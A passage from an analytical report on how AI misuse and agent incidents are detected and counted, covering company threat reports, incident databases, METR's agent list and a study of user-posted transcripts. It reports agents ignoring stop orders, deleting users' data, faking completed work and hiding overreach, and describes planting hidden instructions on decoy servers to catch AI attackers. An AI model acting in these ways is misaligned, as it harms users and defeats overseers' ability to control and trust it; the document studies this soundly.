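Others questioned whether the attack was new. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont told readers that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things", CyberScoop reports. Anthropic had largely conceded this, writing that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools and that their development work went into connecting those tools to the model. The objection is relevant to how severe the threat is, since defences that stop a familiar tool may still stop it when an AI uses it. It does much less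 to weaken the claim that AI can carry out most of an attack, which doesn't require any of the steps to be new.

The third complaint was about motive. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the disclosure a "marketing stunt", and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful, and it ended its account by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence. But admitting that a product helped spies break into government agencies is also embarrassing. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to be wary of the dramatic framing, but a weaker reason to think the campaign never happened.

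It helps to separate the parts of the account by who could check them.

| Anthropic's finding | Who else could check it |
|---|---|
| Roughly 30 targets | The targets, if they kept records of the attempts |
| A handful of intrusions | The victims, whom Anthropic did not name |
| Sponsorship by the Chinese state | Intelligence agencies or security companies that track the group |
| 80–90% of the work done by AI | Nobody without Anthropic's logs |
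| The model's invented findings | Nobody without Anthropic's logs |

The most widely quoted number is one of the hardest to check. The reported errors come from the same logs but are somewhat easier to believe because they make the company's product look worse. The case is good evidence that people used a model to carry out much of a real intrusion, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

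CyberScoop reports that other specialists, unlike the critics, thought at the time that the case confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking. Anthropic had shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of it privately.

Anthropic responded more fully in September 2026 with a longer report on misuse that has a section for indicators of compromise. The report also contains snippets of malicious code and of the attackers' prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. One case involved Russian-speaking spies who had compromised hotel Wi-Fi networks, a method Microsoft had published a report on two months earlier. The new report provides much better evidence than Anthropic offered in 2025, though it doesn't verify the earlier campaign.

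### Measuring reach as well as use

Propaganda campaigns are different because they are meant to be seen, so investigators can follow the material beyond the company's records and find out who noticed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, did this for two campaigns that hid behind invented journalists and a fake research organisation.

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The rating is low if a campaign's posts stay among its own accounts, and rises as real users, then news outlets, then public figures pick them up. Ben Nimmo, who invented the scale, is now OpenAI's principal investigator.

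The Russian campaign ran the "Social Research Center" in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), local staff did most of the centre's original work and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, which gave OpenAI's investigators an unusual record of what the propagandists said they had achieved.

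In one of these reports, the operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported such an event at one school. A Polish news story about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI gave the campaign a 5, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

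The operators had good reason to exaggerate to their bosses, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. The news stories confirm that the school event and the politician's reaction took place, but are weaker evidence that the Russians caused either one.

The operators behind the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced social media comments in bulk, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

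The table puts these activities beside the Burke Institute campaign that OpenAI had exposed in August.

| Activity | ChatGPT's main job | Reach (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian front in Latin America | Writing internal progress reports | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
| Burke Institute promotion | Writing promotional posts | Low 3 |
| Iranian comments | Writing the comments | 2 |

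In these four cases, the activities that relied most on AI to write what the public saw had the least reach. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Russians used ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Still, the pattern fits OpenAI's conclusion that both campaigns resembled those of the "pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The rating of 5 therefore does not show that AI-written propaganda now reaches politicians.

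AI may have contributed more to the Iranian articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the operators write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, something they would have struggled to do a few years ago. His judgement is informed, but nobody has compared these operators with similar ones working without AI. A campaign's reach also doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. A single politician's reaction can raise a campaign's rating, and OpenAI did not measure opinion in Peru or Poland.

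### The newest reports on cyberattacks

The threat reports on hacking describe a larger role for AI. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that every type of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals, had adopted the way of working it exposed a year earlier. In most of the operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. One group, suspected of links to the criminal collective ShinyHunters, broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. In a related theft, which took about 34 hours, AI agents did nearly all of the work.

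These attacks succeeded against real victims and, according to Anthropic, came from several unconnected groups. But the report's claims about uplift are based on investigators' judgements of how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. Without a comparison group, the investigators can't tell how many of these thefts experienced criminals would have managed without AI.

Google has broader evidence. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16 by Google's threat intelligence group, covers misuse of its Gemini models and of other companies' tools. Google also investigates break-ins for clients, so it sometimes sees attacks from the victim's side. Its conclusions are similar to Anthropic's. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that Google had already found criminals and state-backed groups increasingly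 using AI to automate and scale their attacks.

Agreement between companies with different customers is stronger evidence than two reports from one company, but it isn't fully independent because the companies share some incentives. For example, on the day Google released its threat report, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents the move towards autonomous attacks alongside Google's own AI security product.

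### What the records miss

Developers can't see how people use an open-weight model after downloading it, so careful criminals have the most reason to choose one. The people companies catch misusing hosted models are therefore probably less careful than the average misuser. As open-weight models improve, criminals give up less capability by avoiding hosted ones, and serious misuse could become less visible to companies as it becomes more common.

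OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly appeared to be using more than one company's models. In one case, a Russian campaign asked ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video generator. Each company may see only a harmless-looking part of the activity. When the biology researchers' platform passed their blocked requests to a rival's model, Anthropic couldn't see whether the researchers got an answer.

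In the September 2026 cases, Anthropic found that an attacker had stolen an organisation's API key (a password that lets software use a model) and used it to carry out attacks for about three weeks. The attacker's requests would have appeared under a legitimate customer's account.

Systems built to catch dishonest customers may not cover a company's own employees, experiments and agents. Anthropic had records of the April 2026 intrusions, but nobody looked at them in time, and the company discovered the intrusions only when it went back through its old test runs.

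Some laws require companies to report serious incidents, but otherwise companies decide what to disclose. They may withhold a case to protect a victim, a police investigation or a detection method, or to avoid bad publicity. Anthropic states that its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. These cases can show that something has happened at least once, but they give a distorted picture of what the average misuser does.

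A record with no misuse in it is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their stronger safeguards. Anthropic may well be right, but it could also have found nothing because the few people able to misuse those models were better at hiding it.

### More cases or more looking

Suppose that 1,000 groups misuse a company's models every year. In the first year, the company detects 5% of them and publishes one case in ten, so the public learns of five. In the second year, it hires more investigators, detects 15% and again publishes one case in ten. The public now learns of 15 cases, and a journalist could accurately report that known misuse has tripled, though the number of groups misusing the models hasn't changed.

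After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began building systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier. It changed its detection again after studying the 832 banned accounts. Investigators learn what to search for from each discovery, so one published case tends to help them find others like it. Publishing can also make similar cases harder to find if attackers read the reports and change their behaviour.

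OpenAI's ratings of reach have the same problem. In May 2024, none of the campaigns it had exposed scored above 2, The Record reported at the time. By October 2026 one had scored 5, but two campaigns about American data centres had scored only 1 and 2 that June, according to CyberScoop. Ratings can also change on closer inspection. OpenAI rated one campaign 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. A year later, OpenAI (2025) reported that the campaign's main X account had 172 followers and that no post on it had been shared more than four times.

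To tell whether misuse has increased or they are just finding more of it, companies could run this year's classifier on a random sample of last year's conversations, where they still have them, and compare the result with this year's rate. They could also publish how many conversations they screened, how many investigators they employed and when each case began. If the same classifier, with the same error rate, flagged two conversations per million last year and six per million this year, better detection could not explain the increase. However, misuse might have moved from a rival's service rather than grown overall.

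## Looking for incidents in public sources

People outside an AI company can't search its usage records. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the company also chooses what to report, when and how, when its own agents break out of a test. Laws that require incident reports give outsiders little help. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a handful of developers and don't require anyone to publish the reports.

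Outside investigators therefore start from public information. Volunteers add incidents to the AI Incident Database, an online archive, and the OECD automatically collects news stories for its incident monitor. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. Researchers also collect transcripts of AI conversations that users post online, and run decoy servers, which are set up only to attract attackers and record what they do.

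| Source | How a case gets in | How long it takes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A volunteer submits a report and an editor accepts it | A day to several years | Harms nobody has written about |
| OECD monitor | Software groups news stories and a language model labels them | Probably days after the coverage | Harms outside the news |
| METR list | METR selects it from tests, company documents and private disclosures | Irregular | Whatever companies miss or withhold |
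| Shared transcripts | A user posts a screenshot or chat link and a model scores it | Minutes, in principle | Private use, and deception nobody noticed |
| Decoy servers | An attacker connects to the decoy | Seconds | Attacks on chosen victims |

### Why most incidents never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI had a part in it and make a record. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Because the losses compound, fewer than 2% of incidents would pass all six filters if each filter let through half of those that reached it.

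Some incidents reach public sources far more easily than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can go viral within hours, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear in any incident database, because no single applicant can see the pattern and no journalist looks for it.

Gradual harms have the same difficulty. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event anyone could report. All the accounts in its data come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from children. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases over-represent large English-speaking AI companies, so a ranking of companies by number of incidents partly reflects how much press coverage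 each one gets.

### Two databases built mostly from news

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses "where an AI system is implicated". When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit stories they happen to have read. The database therefore partly reflects what a small group of people reads, though human editors check their submissions.

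Incidents can enter the database long after they happen. New entries on its front page in September 2026 included the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a network of licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. A local television station had reported his arrest in October 2022, but contributors were slow to add the case. Another new entry concerned a knife attack on three boys in Zürich in October 2024, which the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. Here the evidence of ChatGPT's use took a long time to become public, appearing in coverage of the indictment as the trial approached. Counting incidents by date of entry would place both in September 2026.

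The OECD monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues looked. Its description of itself as an "automated media discourse monitor" is accurate. A news service supplies groups of articles that appear to cover the same event, and a language model classifies each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software compares articles within a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper reports a death in March and the family sues in June, the monitor may count the lawsuit as a second incident.

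Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The same search of the smaller AI Incident Database found 12 matches for 2025, of which six were individual cases, twice as many as in the monitor.

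The monitor's labels can also be wrong. In August 2026 it recorded a news story about more than 300 incidents as one, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Another entry, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt*, describes an attack that Google stopped before it did harm. That was a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but the model labelled it an incident because harm "was only averted through intervention". An investigator who relied on the label would move the risk from "attempted in the world" to "succeeded in the world".

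### Counting entries and reading them

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test a news-based incident count, because companies testing them in California must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those official reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the official monthly total reached 22. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for late reporting raised it to only 0.199.

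The delay between an event and its report averaged 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because a few very late reports can inflate an average but hardly affect a median. Even so, the delays differ too much for an analyst to apply a single correction across the whole database.

Reading the entries was more productive. Abraham and colleagues used the reports alone to pick out the events that had changed the number of driverless cars on the road: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's deployment there in 2022 and Cruise's exit after an accident in 2023. They already knew the industry's history, so this wasn't a blind test. Still, it suggests using such databases to find cases and learn how they happened, not to measure whether harm is rising.

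The bias can even change direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage, so a harm could disappear from the news because it had become common. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could happen simply because newspapers publish more about AI.

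Incident databases can also influence the news coverage they collect. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog saying that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a story whose headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". An analyst who found both the post and the story would have only one independent source.

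### METR's list of agent incidents

METR's list is short and much easier to interpret. As of June 2026 it had 44 incidents. METR says 18 came from its own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24, Anthropic had described 21 in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and OpenAI had described three in a blog post. This difference is evidence that Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehaviour, not that its models misbehave seven times as often.

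METR grades each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task (overreach) and by what it did to avoid detection (deception). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But if an agent had erased the evidence, the incident would probably not be on the list.

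In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and kept the 18 cases it thought most interesting. METR believes most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use, though the companies often published few details about them.

METR acknowledges that companies could have missed or withheld much worse incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after the break-in at Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. METR's list stood at 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Many of these may prove trivial, but a list of 44 can't indicate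 how common such behaviour is.

### Transcripts that users post

Users of AI agents often see misbehaviour before anyone else does, and some of them post about it online. With funding from AISI, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, built a system to find these posts and described it in *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for scheming and for "scheming-related" behaviour, which is covert, contrary to what users or developers want, or both. An agent that openly ignores an order to stop therefore counts as scheming-related.

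The system worked in four steps:

1. **Collection.** It gathered posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, include either a term linked to scheming (such as "without permission") or a strong reaction (such as "terrifying"), and carry an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. **Screening.** A fast, cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep anything borderline, and 183,420 posts remained.
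3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and gave a score from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with innocent explanations less plausible. Posts without a transcript were supposed to score 0. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. **Removing duplicates.** Software merged posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product doing the same thing within 60 days. A further review of the larger groups split or merged a few of them, leaving 698 incidents. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop, accounted for 112 posts.

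The 183,420 posts were those that an inexpensive model had not ruled out, so the paper's summary overstates what they were by calling them transcripts. Only about one in 200 scored 5 or more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counted. Thirty scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

In the only incident to score 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

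Other agents did more damage. Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work, and a Google coding tool that was asked to clear a cache erased a user's entire drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding could explain such cases better than scheming does.

The posts are good evidence that agents sometimes ignore explicit instructions and damage the property of people who never agreed to a test. They are much weaker evidence of strategic scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found some apparent deception, mostly agents pretending to have done work they hadn't done, but write that scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any single incident.

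X is an unusual place to look because its users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts. Employees often can't post their company's transcripts, and less experienced users may not realise that anything odd has happened. The method also depends on someone noticing the deception, so the number of posts could fall if agents became better at deceiving people.

Despite these gaps, transcripts revealed many incidents missing from the AI Incident Database. Journalists are rarely interested in a lost folder, but other programmers may be, and they have a reason to warn each other.

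### Whether agents are misbehaving more often

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. They used the number of posts that passed the first screening to measure how much people were discussing the subject. That number rose from 31,159 to about 53,400 over the same period, or 1.7-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold that growing discussion doesn't explain.

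The rise was far too large to be due to chance, but agents may not have become 2.9 times as likely to misbehave. The division rules out only one alternative explanation, and at least three remain.

People probably used agents much more. OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and over the following months several companies released models better suited to long tasks. The amount of discussion about scheming is a poor measure of how many tasks people gave to agents.

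Posting habits may have changed as well. After a few stories went viral, users who lost files would have known that a clear screenshot attracts attention. If people used agents twice as much in the last month as in the first, and those who saw misbehaviour were 1.45 times as likely to post good evidence, the number of such posts would rise 2.9-fold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate.

The classifier may also account for part of the rise. One model apparently scored every post, so a change of scorer shouldn't explain the rise within the study, but the posts themselves changed as people moved from chatbots to agents. A screenshot of an agent deleting files after being told not to is easier to judge than a chatbot's evasive answer, so the model may have detected a larger share of the incidents by the end.

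Later figures are also difficult to fit to a steady trend. The study became the basis for the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But the study had already counted 319 in the 32 days to mid-March. At the growth rate fitted to the study period, about 47% a month, the monthly total would have been well over 1,000 by July. The number of incidents may have fallen during the spring, or the observatory may have changed how it counted. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the observatory relies on users' posts on X, so a change in what people chose to post could also have caused the dip.

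More people probably encountered misbehaving agents in March 2026 than in October 2025. It is unknown whether an hour of work by an agent had become riskier. Answering that would require companies to release figures on how much people used their agents.

### Other public traces

*Signals in the Noise*, by Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), covers what else an AI system outside human control might leave for outsiders to find. After interviewing 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and human rights investigation, they listed 12 traces and rated each for feasibility and value. Only two rated high on both: transcripts that users post, and output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task required. The others include leaked passwords in public code, unusual budget records and network traffic to the companies that run AI models.

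According to the paper, its methods "have not been validated against real-world incidents, because none have been confirmed". Its ratings are therefore informed opinions about what should work, and the traces' hit rates and false-alarm rates are unknown.

The support for transcripts is also less independent than it looks. Shaffer Shane was the project's expert adviser, and Bollinger and colleagues cite the observatory's results as proof that the method works. Their judgement may still be right, but it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

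Access is another weakness. Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to AI providers the most reliable place to detect a runaway agent and say that outsiders can monitor it without special access. Yet they also write that cloud companies and providers are the ones who can see it. They rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections as low unless regulators can demand data. They are more convincing in their more modest conclusion that public sources can support other kinds of evidence but can't detect loss of control reliably or in real time.

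Their paper appeared in June 2026. Within weeks, companies disclosed the break-ins that AI agents had committed that year, so researchers now have confirmed cases to test the methods on. They could search public records from before each disclosure and count how many of the 12 traces were visible. A good first case would be the agent that tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, because it argued with the maintainer publicly. In December, the institute behind the seven loss-of-control indicators published *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), which argued that detection still lagged behind what AI could do.

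### Decoy servers

Decoy servers can record attacks that no victim or journalist reports. A researcher connects a computer to the internet, makes it look like a neglected company server and records every command that visitors type. Because it has no legitimate users, almost anyone who tries to log in is an attacker or someone scanning for weak machines.

The difficult part is telling whether an AI agent is behind an attack. Most automated attacks come from simple scripts, which send the same commands whatever the server replies. A person adapts to the replies but needs several seconds to read and type, while an AI agent can adapt and still answer quickly. The researcher can also hide an instruction on the server for any language model that reads it to run a harmless, unusual command. A script would ignore the instruction and a human hacker would probably see through it, so a visitor that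 runs the command is likely to be an AI agent.

None of these tests is conclusive. A person can paste in commands at machine speed, and a well-built agent may ignore hidden instructions. A script that someone wrote with AI's help will look like any other script, so decoys can detect AI carrying out an attack but not AI that helped prepare one.

Decoys are also more likely to catch criminals who try every machine they can find than spies targeting a particular ministry, who may never come near one. A break-in to a decoy does no harm, because the decoy has nothing worth stealing and its owner wanted the attack. The break-in is therefore good evidence that someone has attempted an AI-run attack, but no evidence that such an attack has succeeded against a real victim.

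### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a researcher examines 10,000 attacks on decoy servers and finds none by AI agents. AI agents' true share of attacks could still be above zero, but a simple calculation gives an upper limit.

If a fraction *p* of all attacks came from AI agents, the chance of seeing none in *n* attacks would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, this bound is almost exactly 3 ÷ *n* (the *rule of three*), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 attacks, the bound is 0.03%.

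That figure holds only if the researcher would recognise every AI agent. If the tests catch only a fraction *s* of them (the detector's *sensitivity*), the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*).

| Attacks checked, none identified as AI | Sensitivity | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3% |

The last row shows how much the limit depends on the detector. A researcher who has never tested the detector against known AI agents can't say whether the limit is 0.03% or 3%, and can't find out by checking more attacks.

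The rule also requires the cases checked to be a fair sample of the cases that matter. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no sandbagging in 183,420 posts, which would give an upper bound of 0.0016% under the rule. That figure would be meaningless, because sandbagging happens in tests and their search covered posts about ordinary use.

The rule is also useful for judging a detector's false alarms. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked their scoring model on 52 posts that two people had also scored, and the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two people agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but even if the model had wrongly passed none of the 52, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8% under the rule. Only 0.5% of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so a much lower false-alarm rate could account for most of those 895 posts, and the check is too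 small to rule that out. Reviewing 300 of the 895 at random would be more informative. If none were mistakes, the share of false alarms among the 895 would be at most about 1% by the same rule.

### Estimating what two databases missed

Investigators can use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many cases neither contains. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals, and researchers also use it to estimate deaths. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses data on which reporting systems recorded each known incident to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded.

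Suppose one database has 60 incidents of some kind, another has 50, and 15 appear in both. The second database has therefore found 15 of the first one's 60, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all incidents, its 50 must be a quarter of the total:

60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

Together the databases contain 95 different incidents (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. Because the databases share so few cases, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 130 to 260.

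The calculation assumes that appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. This is usually false for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on largely the same sources. Suppose there were 400 incidents, only 200 of which reached the news, and each database picked its cases independently from those 200. On average they would still share 15, and the calculation would still give 200, leaving out the 200 incidents that never reached the news.

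Matching errors can instead make the estimate too high. If the two databases described five of the shared incidents so differently that nobody recognised them as the same, the overlap would fall to ten and the estimate would rise to 300. Duplicates within a database also inflate the estimate. If ten of the 60 entries were repeats, the correct calculation would be 50 × 50 ÷ 15, or about 167. This is a serious problem in practice because the OECD monitor contains duplicates.

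*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examines six conditions for using the method on incomplete logs of what AI agents have done. It uses only synthetic data, so it doesn't show that real logs meet those conditions. A third source can help because analysts can then check whether some pairs of sources overlap more than they should, but three sources that all rely on newspapers will still miss incidents that newspapers don't report.

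Two sources that miss incidents for unrelated reasons, such as a hospital's patient records and an AI company's safety logs, would be a better pair than two news-based databases, but outsiders can rarely see either. Outsiders who have only the news-based databases should remove duplicates and match the entries by hand, then treat the result as a rough minimum.

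## Checking whether a reported first case is real

Removing duplicates from a database does not correct false entries, and reports of a first case need the most careful checking. Journalists repeat these reports quickly because they are news, and there is no earlier case to compare them with. A mistake about the first case also does more damage than one about the hundredth, because lead time ends at the first verified harm.

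### Six questions to ask

An investigator can ask six questions about a reported first case. The first two are usually the quickest to answer, and a "no" to either may make the rest unnecessary.

1. **Did it happen outside a test?** Researchers build dangerous software to study it, and the code alone may not show who wrote it or why.
2. **Was there a victim, or at least a real attempt?** A ransom payment or a damaged computer would show this. A malicious program that has never run on anyone's machine has harmed nobody.
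3. **What shows that AI was involved?** The best evidence is a record of the instructions people gave a model and what it did next. The style of a piece of code is weaker evidence, and the speed of an attack is weaker still, since ordinary scripts are fast too.
4. **Would it have happened without AI?** This matters if the claim is about uplift, but not if it is only that criminals have used AI.
5. **Who benefits from the claim?** A commercial motive is a reason to look harder, as in the dispute over Anthropic's espionage case, but it doesn't make a claim false. People who deny a claim may have motives too.
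6. **Can anyone else check it?** Good candidates are the victim, the maker of the software or a rival security company with its own evidence. Ten news stories based on one announcement count as one source.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET (2025) named the program PromptLock and wrote that it could copy files out of a computer and encrypt them. The program contained written instructions for a language model, which produced the attack code while the program ran. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity response team, identifies the model as the open-weight gpt-oss:20b.

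The evidence of AI involvement was excellent because the instructions were in the program, but there was no evidence of a victim. ESET had found the code on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload suspicious files for analysis, so its presence there did not show that it had infected anybody. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET stressed it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and considered it a proof of concept or unfinished work.

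That caveat was less prominent than the word "first". ESET put "the first AI-powered ransomware" in the headline of its 27 August press release and called the threat "very real". TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* included "why we should all be worried" in its headline. The Thai team repeated the claim the next day but kept the caveat.

The code came from New York University, where the doctoral candidate Md Raz and several colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* attributes the confusion to the researchers uploading their prototype. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned where the code came from two days after its announcement. The company added a correction to its original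 post on 3 September, eight days after publishing it.

ESET still maintains that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. This is defensible if "AI-powered ransomware" means a type of software, but criminals had not started extorting money with it. The OECD monitor handled the case well by recording it, in *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), as a proof of concept that had caused no actual harm.

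The broader worry about AI-enabled malware was reasonable. In November 2025, Google reported that attackers were using new kinds of it in active operations. That report was better evidence of criminal use than PromptLock, which showed only that somebody could build such a program.

### The paper that blamed AI for most ransomware

A paper from the same year had the opposite weakness, with thousands of real victims but no clear evidence of AI. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., April 2025) analyzed more than 2,800 ransomware incidents. Two of its four authors were from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two from Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The paper attributed 80.83% of the attacks recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI".

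Even if that figure had been right, it would not have meant that AI played a part in 80% of attacks. A gang that once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note is a "threat actor utilizing AI", and a count based on gangs would include every attack it made that year, even those that didn't involve AI. The claim became stronger as it spread. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* gives the title of a blog post from MIT's business school as "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". On 11 September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, described the attacks as "powered by" AI and said the statistic "isn't theoretical".

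Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, objected that the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group was using AI. The paper also described Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. Beaumont thought the paper resembled marketing. Techzine reports that specialists could not tell how the paper's researchers had determined that AI was involved in any of the attacks. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* notes that another well-known researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's methods.

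MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the blog post a more neutral title. By then the figure had circulated for at least five months, far longer than the mistake about PromptLock. Anyone who opened the paper could have seen that it gave no method for the figure, but the people repeating the number apparently relied on MIT's name.

Beaumont went further than the evidence allows when he wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his reasoning that companies responding to break-ins find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. That is good evidence against a wholesale change in how attacks begin. But a criminal can steal a password with a phishing email that AI wrote, and the investigators may record only the stolen password. The true share of ransomware attacks that use AI is unknown,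 and the paper's collapse doesn't show that it is zero.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

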